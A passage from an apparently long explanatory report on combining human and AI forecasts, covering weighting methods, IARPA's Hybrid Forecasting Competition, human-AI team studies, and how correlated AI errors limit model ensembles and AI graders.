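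The method works poorly with about five people because it multiplies the random error in the two averages. In an experiment with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%. It is therefore a poor choice for rare events such as missed shipments.

The machine forecast already gives the organiser an estimate of what the records imply, so people's guesses about each other's forecasts are mainly useful for detecting a rumour that all the buyers have heard but that isn't in the records. If everyone has heard the driver's story and expects the others to have heard it too, the gap between their own forecasts and their guesses about others' is close to zero, and pivoting won't count the story a second time.

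### Learning the weights from past questions

Once enough questions have resolved, the organiser can estimate the overlap instead of assuming it. The pilot's regression, which adds a constant a to b times the machine's log-odds and c times the people's, can also produce the forecast, a method known as stacking. For the three buyers with separate clues, the right values are a = 0, b = −2 and c = 3. The machine's weight is negative because the buyers' average already contains its evidence. An organiser who requires both weights to be positive would rule out these values.

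Each extra weight estimated from N past questions worsens the score on new questions by roughly 1/(2N) nats per question, or 0.01 nats when N is 50. Estimating separate weights for twenty people would then worsen it by about 0.2 nats, more than twice the gain from adding superforecasters' forecasts to the market price in July 2024. It is usually better to average people's forecasts first and estimate one weight for the average.

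That average can still give more weight to people with good records. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, compared prediction markets with polls in which people stated probabilities. The market beat the polls' simple average in both seasons studied. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, and corrected the result for miscalibration.

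Regression also relies on new questions resembling the old ones. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, fitted weights on all but one topic in a set of social science experiments, then forecast results for the remaining topic. On immigration attitudes, the mean squared error was six times as high as with weights fitted to that topic. For several other topics the error barely changed, and on ForecastBench's questions about prices the weights fitted to other topics did better, perhaps because they were based on more data. The organiser should therefore test weights on a topic that was not used to choose them.

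### When a gain is guaranteed

Byun and Wilder mainly ask what someone can do when they know one forecaster's accuracy but not the other's. In their model, a person knows their own accuracy and receives advice from an unfamiliar AI. A factory with years of machine forecasts and a new group of buyers knows the machine's accuracy but not the buyers', and the mathematics still applies.

Adding a small positive multiple of the newcomer's forecast is certain to lower the mean squared error if, and only if,

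γ < δ × u.

Here u is the share of the variation in outcomes that the known forecaster leaves unexplained, and δ is the lowest covariance the organiser is willing to assume between the newcomer's forecasts and the outcomes. γ is the highest possible covariance between the two forecasters' errors, where an error is the part of a forecast that the truth doesn't account for. If the errors are unrelated or negatively related, any positive δ guarantees a gain. If they are positively related, following the newcomer can repeat the known forecaster's mistakes, so a gain is certain only if u is large enough.

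The earlier example, a delay made up of X and U with variances of 4 and 1, shows why the errors matter more than accuracy. The machine reports X, so u is 0.2. A buyer who reports only U has a covariance with the outcome (δ) of 1. The buyer's error covariance with the machine (γ) is −0.8, because for any given total delay, a larger X means a smaller U. The condition holds easily, and the guaranteed gain is (δu − γ)² divided by the variance of the buyer's forecasts, or (0.2 + 0.8)²/1 = 1, which removes the machine's entire error. A second buyer reads the machine's records and makes random mistakes with a variance of 1. This buyer is twice as accurate as the first, but δu and γ are both 0.8, so the guaranteed gain is zero.

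Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with GPT-5's on 181 ForecastBench questions, and with GPT-5-mini's on the results of 43 survey experiments. The human forecasts in this table are corrected for miscalibration.

| Data | Correlation of human and AI errors | Mean squared error, people | Mean squared error, people and AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForecastBench | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
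| Survey experiments | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, AI told to be contrarian | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

On the survey experiments, adding the ordinary AI forecasts lowered people's error by about 3%, and adding the contrarian ones lowered it by 6%, even though the contrarian forecasts were less accurate on their own. The contrarian prompt on the survey experiments was the only one of twelve pairings of prompt and dataset in which the errors became negatively correlated.

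The ForecastBench correlation is less trustworthy. Before the correction, the experts' Brier score was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451, both far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Telling GPT-5 to give an unreasonable answer improved its score to 0.216. This could be because some outcomes in the data are reversed, which would make two good forecasters appear wrong on the same questions. Unpredictable questions can also raise the correlation if error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, because two people who forecast 50% for every coin toss make identical errors.

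### Blending a machine with a market price

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater that combines forecasts from several AI agents that each search the news. They tested it on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, then found which weighted average of its forecast and the market price gave the best Brier score.

| Forecast | Weight in the blend (95% interval) | Brier score |
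| --- | --- | --- |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.111 |
| Blend | n/a | 0.106 |

The system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two still improved on the price by about 4%. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would be.

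On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075, the price 0.097 and the blend 0.079. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing on these questions. But the 0.075 seems to come from a version that had the price in its prompt, so the blend counted the price twice. Without the price, the system scored 0.085. Organisers can therefore also combine human and machine forecasts by putting the human forecast in the prompt, as long as they don't add it again afterwards.

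Asking a language model to do all the combining is riskier. A model that read ten AI forecasts and produced its own scored 0.117, worse than their simple average (0.114), because it gave outliers too much weight. A model that searched for facts to settle the disagreements, and replaced the average only when highly confident, did better, scoring 0.1125. A factory could likewise use a model to identify where its buyers disagree and a formula to combine the numbers.

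### Why the gain can shrink as machines improve

For any weight w on the machine, the Brier score of a blend of probabilities is

w × machine's score + (1 − w) × people's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The last term is the benefit of disagreement. The AIA figures imply a D of about 0.043, or a typical gap of 21 percentage points between the system and the market.

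If a later system matches the market's score of 0.111 but typically differs from the price by only 10 points, the best blend scores about 0.108. The gain over the price then falls from 0.005 to 0.0025, even though the machine has become more accurate. With a typical gap of 5 points, the gain is only 0.0006. If the equally accurate machine still differed from the price by 21 points, the gain would grow to 0.011.

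An organiser can measure D before any question resolves. If people and the machine are equally accurate, a weighted average of their forecasts can gain at most D/4. Adding up separate clues could still gain more, even when D is small, because three buyers who each move slightly away from the machine's forecast may together justify a big move.

### Choosing a method

The method also depends on whether people saw the machine's forecast. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tracked what users of Estimize, a website for forecasting company earnings, read before they answered. The more public information users viewed, the less weight they gave to their private information. If the three buyers gave their clues only half the proper weight, each would report 74%, and adding up their clues would give 81% instead of 89%. Weights fitted to answers that people gave before seeing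 the machine's forecast are therefore wrong for answers they gave afterwards.

The numbers of questions in this table are rough guides. "Shift" means a person's log-odds minus the machine's.

| Resolved questions | People had not seen the machine's forecast | People had seen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 50 | Use a fixed weight. If people gave adjustments and listed their facts, add each separate clue to the machine's forecast once. With several dozen people and no extreme probabilities, consider pivoting. | Start from the machine's forecast and add the average shift once. Add more only if the listed facts are clearly separate. |
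| About 50 to a few hundred | Fit the regression with one average for all the people. | Fit one multiplier for the average shift. |
| Several hundred or more | Add weights for track record or topic, and keep them only if they help on later questions. | Do the same with a separate set of weights. If people also answered beforehand, test whether their first answers work better. |

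## What hybrid forecasting programmes have measured

Most of the experiments described so far test a single step, such as when to show people the machine's forecast or how to weight their answers. The fullest test of all the steps together is the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2017 to 2020.

### Aims, teams and rules

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme pooled people's forecasts of world events. *HFC Proposers’ Day* (Goldstein, 2016), a briefing for researchers who wanted to join IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), reports that ACE's winning team beat the benchmark methods by more than 50%. HFC's goal was to do substantially better than ACE's best methods by adding machines. IARPA also planned 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to decide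 which ones deserved people's attention.

The plan excluded machine models that used no human forecasts, on the grounds that intelligence work would always involve an analyst. The official comparison was between the competing systems and a human crowd like ACE's. The competition therefore measured how much machines improve on a human crowd. An organiser who already has a good machine forecast needs to know how much human input would improve it.

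IARPA funded three teams, led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and the University of Southern California (USC) (Intelligence Community News, *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, August 2017). HRL wanted people and algorithms to work as equals in one crowd. It hoped to keep volunteers interested with game elements instead of money (HRL Laboratories, *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, 2017). BBN, whose contract was worth $14.5 million (Raytheon, 2018), gave forecasters search tools and alerts about new information. Its system combined their forecasts automatically, giving more weight to people who had been accurate before (Military Embedded Systems).

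In the first trial, in 2018, hundreds of volunteers and paid online workers answered more than 150 questions alongside machine models. Beger (2019) worked on one of the teams. IARPA also ran a parallel prize contest that gave outsiders the same questions and the same stream of human forecasts.

By February 2020, USC and BBN were the finalists. *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (Mesch, 2020), an article published by USC, reports that USC's system beat two competing systems in 2019. The rivals don't seem to have published their own scores. IARPA had planned a four-year programme but finished the research in May 2020, after nearly three years. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* describes the main achievement as a 10% gain in accuracy over human-only forecasting, which matches USC's result in the 2019 trial.

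### The 2019 trial

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* gives detailed results for USC's system, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). The trial ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions on subjects such as exchange rates, oil production, elections and flu cases. SAGE had 547 forecasters. Another 538 people from the same pool used a control platform, run by the competition's testers, that had no charts or machine forecasts.

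The forecasters were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. SAGE's forecasters received $20 for each week in which they made at least five forecasts. Those who took part often enough could also win accuracy prizes of $50, $100 or $200 halfway through and at the end.

The competition's Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a 50-50 forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. SAGE's best official entry scored 0.3065 and the control's best scored 0.3398, a reduction of just under 10%. The standardised difference was small, at 0.126. Each side had 40 official entries that combined its forecasts in different ways, so picking the best one probably overstates each side's accuracy a little.

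### Where SAGE's advantage came from

The comparison was less even than it looks. SAGE's best entry used the control group's forecasts as well as those of its own users, so it drew on 1,085 people while the control had 538. The SAGE team later recalculated the scores to see how much each part of the system had contributed:

| What the recalculated forecast used | Advantage over the control's best entry | Share of the full advantage |
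| --- | --- | --- |
| Control group's forecasts, SAGE's combining formula | 0.010 | 31% |
| Both groups' forecasts, SAGE's combining formula | 0.032 | 97% |
| Both groups' forecasts and the machine models | 0.033 | 100% |

About two-thirds of the advantage came from adding SAGE's users. They may have helped because many of them had seen the models' forecasts or because a crowd twice as large is more accurate, but the recalculation can't separate the two effects.

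Adding the models last also understates their contribution, because forecasts from people who have seen a model's forecast already include some of the model's information. In a separate analysis of questions that the best model covered, crowds who could see model forecasts were 6% more accurate than crowds who couldn't. Adding the models to the formula improved accuracy by another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own. The time-series models covered only about 45% of the questions, so gains of this size would improve the overall score by roughly 4%, well short of the full 10%.

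The combining formula used only the most recent 40% of forecasts on each question. It gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources. It differed from less successful formulas mainly by extremising less. It moved the average towards 50% early in the season, when nobody had much of a record, and slightly away from 50% by the end.

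A model's forecast counted as much as those of eight average forecasters on time-series questions and four on other questions, where the models were cruder. The models therefore had the most influence where few people had answered. On a time-series question, a model had 7% of the total weight (8/108) if 100 average forecasters had answered, and half if only eight had. When the team removed forecasters at random, the combined forecast lost less accuracy if it included the models. For an organiser with hundreds of questions and a few dozen willing people, this protection against low participation may matter more than the small gain on questions that many people answer.

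### What people did with the models' forecasts

The SAGE team randomly assigned its users to three versions of the platform. It standardised the scores on each question so that zero is the average, and lower scores are better.

| What people saw | Number of people | Average | Median | Cut-off for the best quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control platform | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
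| Charts of past data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a model's forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts, forecast and tools to adjust the model | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best average and median scores, so SAGE's typical user was no more accurate than someone working without charts or models. Only the more skilled forecasters gained from seeing a model's forecast. They gained most on the 177 questions with charts, scoring −0.618 with the model's forecast, compared with −0.545 for the control group.

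The team had added the adjustment tools because earlier research suggested that people trust an algorithm more if they can change it, but users made little use of the tools.

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) estimated how far SAGE's users moved towards the models by comparing people who saw a model's forecast with people who saw only charts for the same question. On average, people gave a weight of 0.86 to their own view and 0.14 to the model, whereas people in the experiments on advice described earlier gave a machine's forecast about half the weight or more. The study also found that only the best forecasters relied on the models when the models were likely to do well, which helps to explain why only skilled people benefited.

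Such stubbornness is bad for the individual's score but leaves more private information in the forecasts for the organiser's formula to use.

### Different mistakes

The machine models were simple by today's standards. The most successful one averaged two standard methods that extrapolate from a series' past values. It beat 27 other candidates, including neural networks, partly because the teams had little data to train more complicated models. On 153 questions, it was more accurate than the average person but slightly less accurate than the best combination of human forecasts.

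Across questions, the correlation between the model's score and that of the human combination was only 0.3, so they often did badly on different questions. Some of the models' worst forecasts came from faulty data. For example, official sources revised past figures, and the system sometimes matched a question to a poorly suited series. A person who checked the right website would avoid that mistake, as would a machine with a better data feed, so the low correlation doesn't measure only people's private information.

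The team tried to work out in advance which questions to leave to the machine, but no feature of the questions or the data gave a clear answer. Late in the season, a statistical model was only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions the machine would beat the human benchmark on. Given one question where the machine would win and one where it wouldn't, the model would have correctly identified which was which 60% of the time. It was somewhat better (69%) at spotting machine forecasts that would do worse than giving every answer the same probability. A factory could use a filter like that to send suspicious forecasts to a person for checking.

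### Training people and assigning questions

SAGE randomly assigned some of its users to a half-hour of training. A cartoon story explained probability, how each model worked, and how to avoid trusting a model too much or too little. The others read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. The trained group did better afterwards by 0.56 standard deviations, a respectable effect for half an hour. The course taught both general forecasting skills and the use of models, so it is unclear which part helped. People who saw an animated version did better than those who saw still pictures.

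SAGE also tested a recommender that ranked questions for each person by their interests and their record on similar questions. After two months, its users began to outperform people who were all shown the same ranking, and their advantage settled at around 7%.

The team then simulated some further ways to use people's time. It started with a plain average of all the human forecasts and removed some of them:

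| Forecasts kept | Share of all forecasts | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.397 |
| A random selection | 62% | 0.402 |
| Those left after regularly dropping the least accurate people | 61% | 0.376 |
| The same, with a limit on forecasts for popular questions | 38% | 0.375 |

Leaving out 62% of the forecasts improved the score by more than 5%. These gains are at least as large as those from adding the models to the formula, and an organiser can get them without any machine forecast. But a rule that drops inaccurate people could remove someone who is usually wrong but occasionally knows something nobody else does.

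### How much private information the trial could find

The competition did little to attract people with private information. In *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), the SAGE team wrote that it paid forecasters “for participation, not for accuracy”. The 2019 prizes partly rewarded accuracy, but a person could win one by agreeing with a good model, and nobody earned anything for improving on the machine's forecast. The rules favoured keeping people in the study and limited the teams' power to add rewards for performance.

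Online workers also had no special access to the events. A Mechanical Turk worker in Ohio is unlikely to hear anything from inside Venezuela's oil industry. Workers could choose questions they felt they knew about, which helped, but the competition did not seek out people who, like the foundry's driver, had direct access to relevant information.

SAGE's human forecasters had information that the time-series models lacked, because the models couldn't use news reports as input. Mesch describes a question about whether North Korea would test a missile before July. The forecasters correctly expected a test, although there had been none for seven months. A forecast based only on those months would probably have missed it. In 2019, following the news was enough to give someone private information, but an AI system that searches the web would now find the same articles in seconds.

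The trial therefore probably overstates how much a similar crowd would add to current machine forecasts. It may also understate how much well-placed people could add, because it recruited hardly any of them.

### Choosing the right comparison

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed a broader set of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their results are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation higher than another's.

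| Comparison | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The first two rows describe largely the same experiments. A developer can advertise a hybrid system using the first, but someone deciding whether to pay for human input needs the second. SAGE's 10% gain over a human crowd belongs with the first row, as does an example in Goldstein's briefing, where averaging polls, economic models and expert predictions cut the error in forecasting US presidential elections by about 40% compared with a typical single method. The best single method might have done nearly as well as the averaged forecast. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of the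 field, concludes that hybrid systems often improve accuracy. This is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' results, because a hybrid can improve on a human crowd or a typical method without beating the best single method.

In two tasks from one experiment, people working with AI beat AI alone only where people were the more accurate to begin with. AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own answer. SAGE's skilled forecasters fit that explanation.

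In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so the −0.23 mainly measures how well people use advice. It doesn't rule out that a formula could improve the AI's answer by combining it with an independent human one. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive (+0.22) but far from statistically significant.

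Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, took the final decision away from the person who sees the advice. A person and a machine answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. The rule gives the right answer in three cases:

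- the first person and the machine are both right (56%)
- the machine is wrong, but both people are right (9.8%)
- the first person is wrong, but the machine and the second person are right (16.8%).

The combined accuracy is 82.6%, higher than that of the machine alone or a majority vote of three people (78.4%). But if the machine is right more than about 84% of the time, adding the people lowers accuracy.

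In practice, the mistakes aren't independent. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, including 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. On all six, it beat the three-person vote by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it did worse than the machine alone. This supports using the rule where the law or public trust requires a person to approve each decision, but not where accuracy is the only concern.

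Two analyses of the competition's data gave different impressions of the human forecasters. In SAGE's analysis, a weighted combination of many people's forecasts slightly outperformed the models, while Berger and colleagues' rule used forecasts from only one or two people at a time. A test of individuals doesn't show organisers that a crowd has nothing to add.

### A tournament without private information

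Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared people with much stronger machines. In autumn 2025, they took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training to predict which would raise the most. The managers and the models compared projects in pairs, while each investor ranked all 30.

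| Forecaster | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor and best model, averaged | 0.67 |
| Best model and another strong model, averaged | 0.77 |

Averaging the best investor's ranking equally with the best model's produced a worse ranking (0.67) than the model's alone (0.74). But a plain average can hide useful knowledge, as in the earlier example of the two-part delay. The published figures allow a rough check of whether that happened here. To produce an average of 0.67, the two rankings must have had a correlation of about 0.58. With that much overlap, even ideal weights would leave the model's 0.74 almost unchanged. As far as 30 projects can show, the investor had no useful information to add to the model's ranking.

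The design made that likely. Everyone worked from the same 500-word summaries, written by GPT-5. Csaszar and colleagues removed the projects' names, the amounts raised so far and the backers' comments. The investors worked on camera without a search engine, so they couldn't call a supplier or ask a friend in the industry about the founders. This made the contest fair but removed most of the reasons for consulting an investor. The investors could contribute only their general experience, which added little on this task.

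The managers were poor at ordering the mediocre projects but spotted the big winners about as well as several of the leading models. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. For a venture fund, spotting winners could matter more than the overall correlation. Csaszar and colleagues don't report whether adding the managers' choices to a model's would have found more of them.

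### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons match. SAGE beat people, and the later studies mostly asked whether a hybrid could beat a machine. What remains depends largely on whether people had information that the machine lacked:

| Study | Information that only people had | How the forecasts were combined | Result against the machine or the better partner |
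| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | Recent news | Weighted formula | Not the official comparison |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Varied by experiment | Usually by the person | Worse on average |
| Berger and colleagues | Varied by dataset | Second person settled disagreements | Worse on all six datasets |
| Csaszar and colleagues | General experience only | Equal average | No gain |

Blending Bridgewater's AI forecaster with market prices improved on the AI system alone by about 16%. Traders choose the markets they know about, can look for information wherever they like, and lose money when they are wrong. SAGE's workers were also free to search, but had little reason to do so for any particular question.

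Higher pay alone wouldn't have changed the Kickstarter result, because the investors had no way to find out anything new. They received $400 each, and the best one earned another $400, far more than SAGE's weekly $20. Incentives for effort are only useful where effort can uncover new information, for example by visiting a supplier.

How much a crowd adds also depends on the type of task. It can add a lot when the machine extrapolates from old figures and the world has just changed, but much less when the machine reads the same text as the crowd and weighs it more consistently. An organiser can judge which case applies by finding the questions where the crowd's forecasts differ most from the machine's and asking what the people knew.

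### Superforecasters with current AI

Nobody seems to have published a trial that combines superforecasters' forecasts with those of a leading 2026 system. The closest recent experiment is Ming's pilot, which recruited students and other adults in Berkeley with flyers and paid them $20 a session. The larger trial of AI assistants used ordinary participants and older models.

Metaculus's Pros and bots nearly tied in spring 2026. The near tie doesn't show whether their forecasts reflected the same information, but those forecasts may be suitable data for testing this. Someone with both sets could run the regression from the pilot. The season's 99 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.04 nats, by the earlier rule of thumb. Adding the summer's questions would make the test more sensitive, as long as the regression allowed for changes in the bots between seasons.

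Such a test should also include the cheaper alternative of adding another AI system instead of people. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, studied combinations of language models on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Many of the leading models made such similar forecasts that adding one more helped little. The best combinations included accurate models whose forecasts differed from the rest, notably Grok 4. In the Kickstarter tournament, adding a second strong model to the best one did better than adding the best investor, although the small gain over the best model alone could have been luck. An organiser with $400 to spend on a question should therefore compare adding a well-placed person with adding the most useful second model.

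## Where AI systems make the same mistakes

Whether a second model or a well-placed person adds more depends largely on how often AI systems make the same mistakes, which also matters to anyone using human reports to check those systems. If ten systems read the foundry's delivery records and all give a 5% chance of a missed shipment, an eleventh will probably give a similar figure, and the factory will learn little from it. A systematic blind spot is a class of questions on which AI systems err in the same direction, so asking more systems doesn't help. The parity with superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute reported doesn't rule out such blind spots, because forecasts can be accurate on average and still be poor for one class of questions.

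### Why agreement is weak evidence

AI systems can agree for reasons other than being right. Companies train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods, such as adjusting models to produce answers that people rate highly. Systems that search the web find the same articles, including mistaken ones. On ForecastBench's market questions, they can also all start from the same price, as Dominus points out.

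Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors that average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of

s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding forecasters shrinks (1 − r)/n but leaves r alone. With s² set to 1, the results are:

| Forecasters averaged | Error variance if r = 0.8 | Error variance if r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
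| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When the correlation r between models' errors is 0.8, averaging three models instead of using one removes 13% of the error variance, and averaging an unlimited number removes only 20%. Adding a forecast from one person whose error variance is twice a single model's, but whose errors are unrelated to the models', helps more than adding all those models. Combining that person's forecast with the unlimited models' average in the best proportions lowers the error variance from 0.80 to 0.57 of a single model's.

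The formula does not account for any bias that all the forecasters share. If every model overstates the chance of "yes" by 10 percentage points, their average will also overstate it by 10 points.

This problem also affects forecasting models that aren't language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* reports that combining the models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub improved accuracy by 34%. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the improvement would have been 97%.

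### How correlated AI forecasts are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had already resolved. The models saw each question and its background but couldn't search the web. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably met in training made almost no difference (0.78). Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula above, compared with Spiro's own figure of 1.3.

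The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so unpredictable events look like shared errors, as in the earlier coin tosses. If the correct forecast were always 50% and two forecasters each missed it by 20 points in independently random directions, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rough correction for unavoidable error. They had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude and 0.183 for GPT-4o. If nobody could have done better than the community, the avoidable parts of Claude's and GPT-4o's errors have a correlation of about 0.66, which is still high. Averaging the two models' forecasts would have scored about 0.157, hardly better than Claude alone. Some of this shared error probably came from missing news that the community could read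 and the models couldn't, so current systems with web search may share less of it.

All three models also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The lean varied by subject:

| Subject | Questions resolved before / after ChatGPT's launch | Models' lean towards "yes", in points | Community's lean before | Community's lean after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |
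| Society | 31 / 15 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
| Economics | 20 / 11 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |

Before ChatGPT's launch, people's forecasts showed much the same pattern of bias as the models' (a correlation of 0.87 across the five subjects). Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but the human and model figures are based largely on the same outcomes. If a few of the 16 technology questions happened to resolve "no" when "yes" was a reasonable expectation, people and models would both look too optimistic. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but with so few questions, that could easily be chance.

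Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human crowds. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, community forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro estimates that the crowd moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. It also compared forecasts from just before the launch with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, so it doesn't measure how years of chatbot use have affected crowds.

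### Accuracy and diversity

Aitchison and colleagues found that the best combinations of AI forecasters included accurate models whose forecasts differed from the rest. Using 113 Metaculus questions, they compared 101 possible ways to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The best took two forecasts from a small open model that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

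They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. On its own, Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five.

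These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team on the same questions they scored it on and gave no margins of error. They also measured how similar the forecasts were, not how similar their errors were. Two models can give similar forecasts because both are right, and an organiser looking for blind spots needs to distinguish that from shared mistakes.

The benefit of discussion between models seems to depend on diversity too. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, put models in groups of three and let each revise its forecast after reading the others' reasoning. On 202 questions, groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 improved their log score by about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve, and may have got slightly worse.

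### Shared errors outside forecasting

Multiple-choice tests make shared mistakes easier to see because two models can choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time, but independent models would probably match more often because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful for checking one another's answers.

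Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct, so graders overrated models weaker than themselves. Graders also sometimes marked stronger models' correct answers as wrong, so they underrated those models.

Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using only the best model from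 each company lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that human panels are roughly twice as independent, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But the people were scored against their own majority answer, so a mistake most of them shared would count as correct.

A single model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers per question from language models. On hard science questions, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

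Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate that the pairwise correlations implied. That figure rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key or the automatic marking would look the same as a shared failure. On a set of science questions, Chen found that the share every model got wrong rose to 12.7% when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options. When there are options, one of many models may guess the right answer, which hides the shared failure.

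It might seem that a checker from a different company would solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may not help much. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two AI checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both. Choosing a more different pair, with r at 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but cutting each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%, so in this example modestly better checkers help more than more diverse ones.

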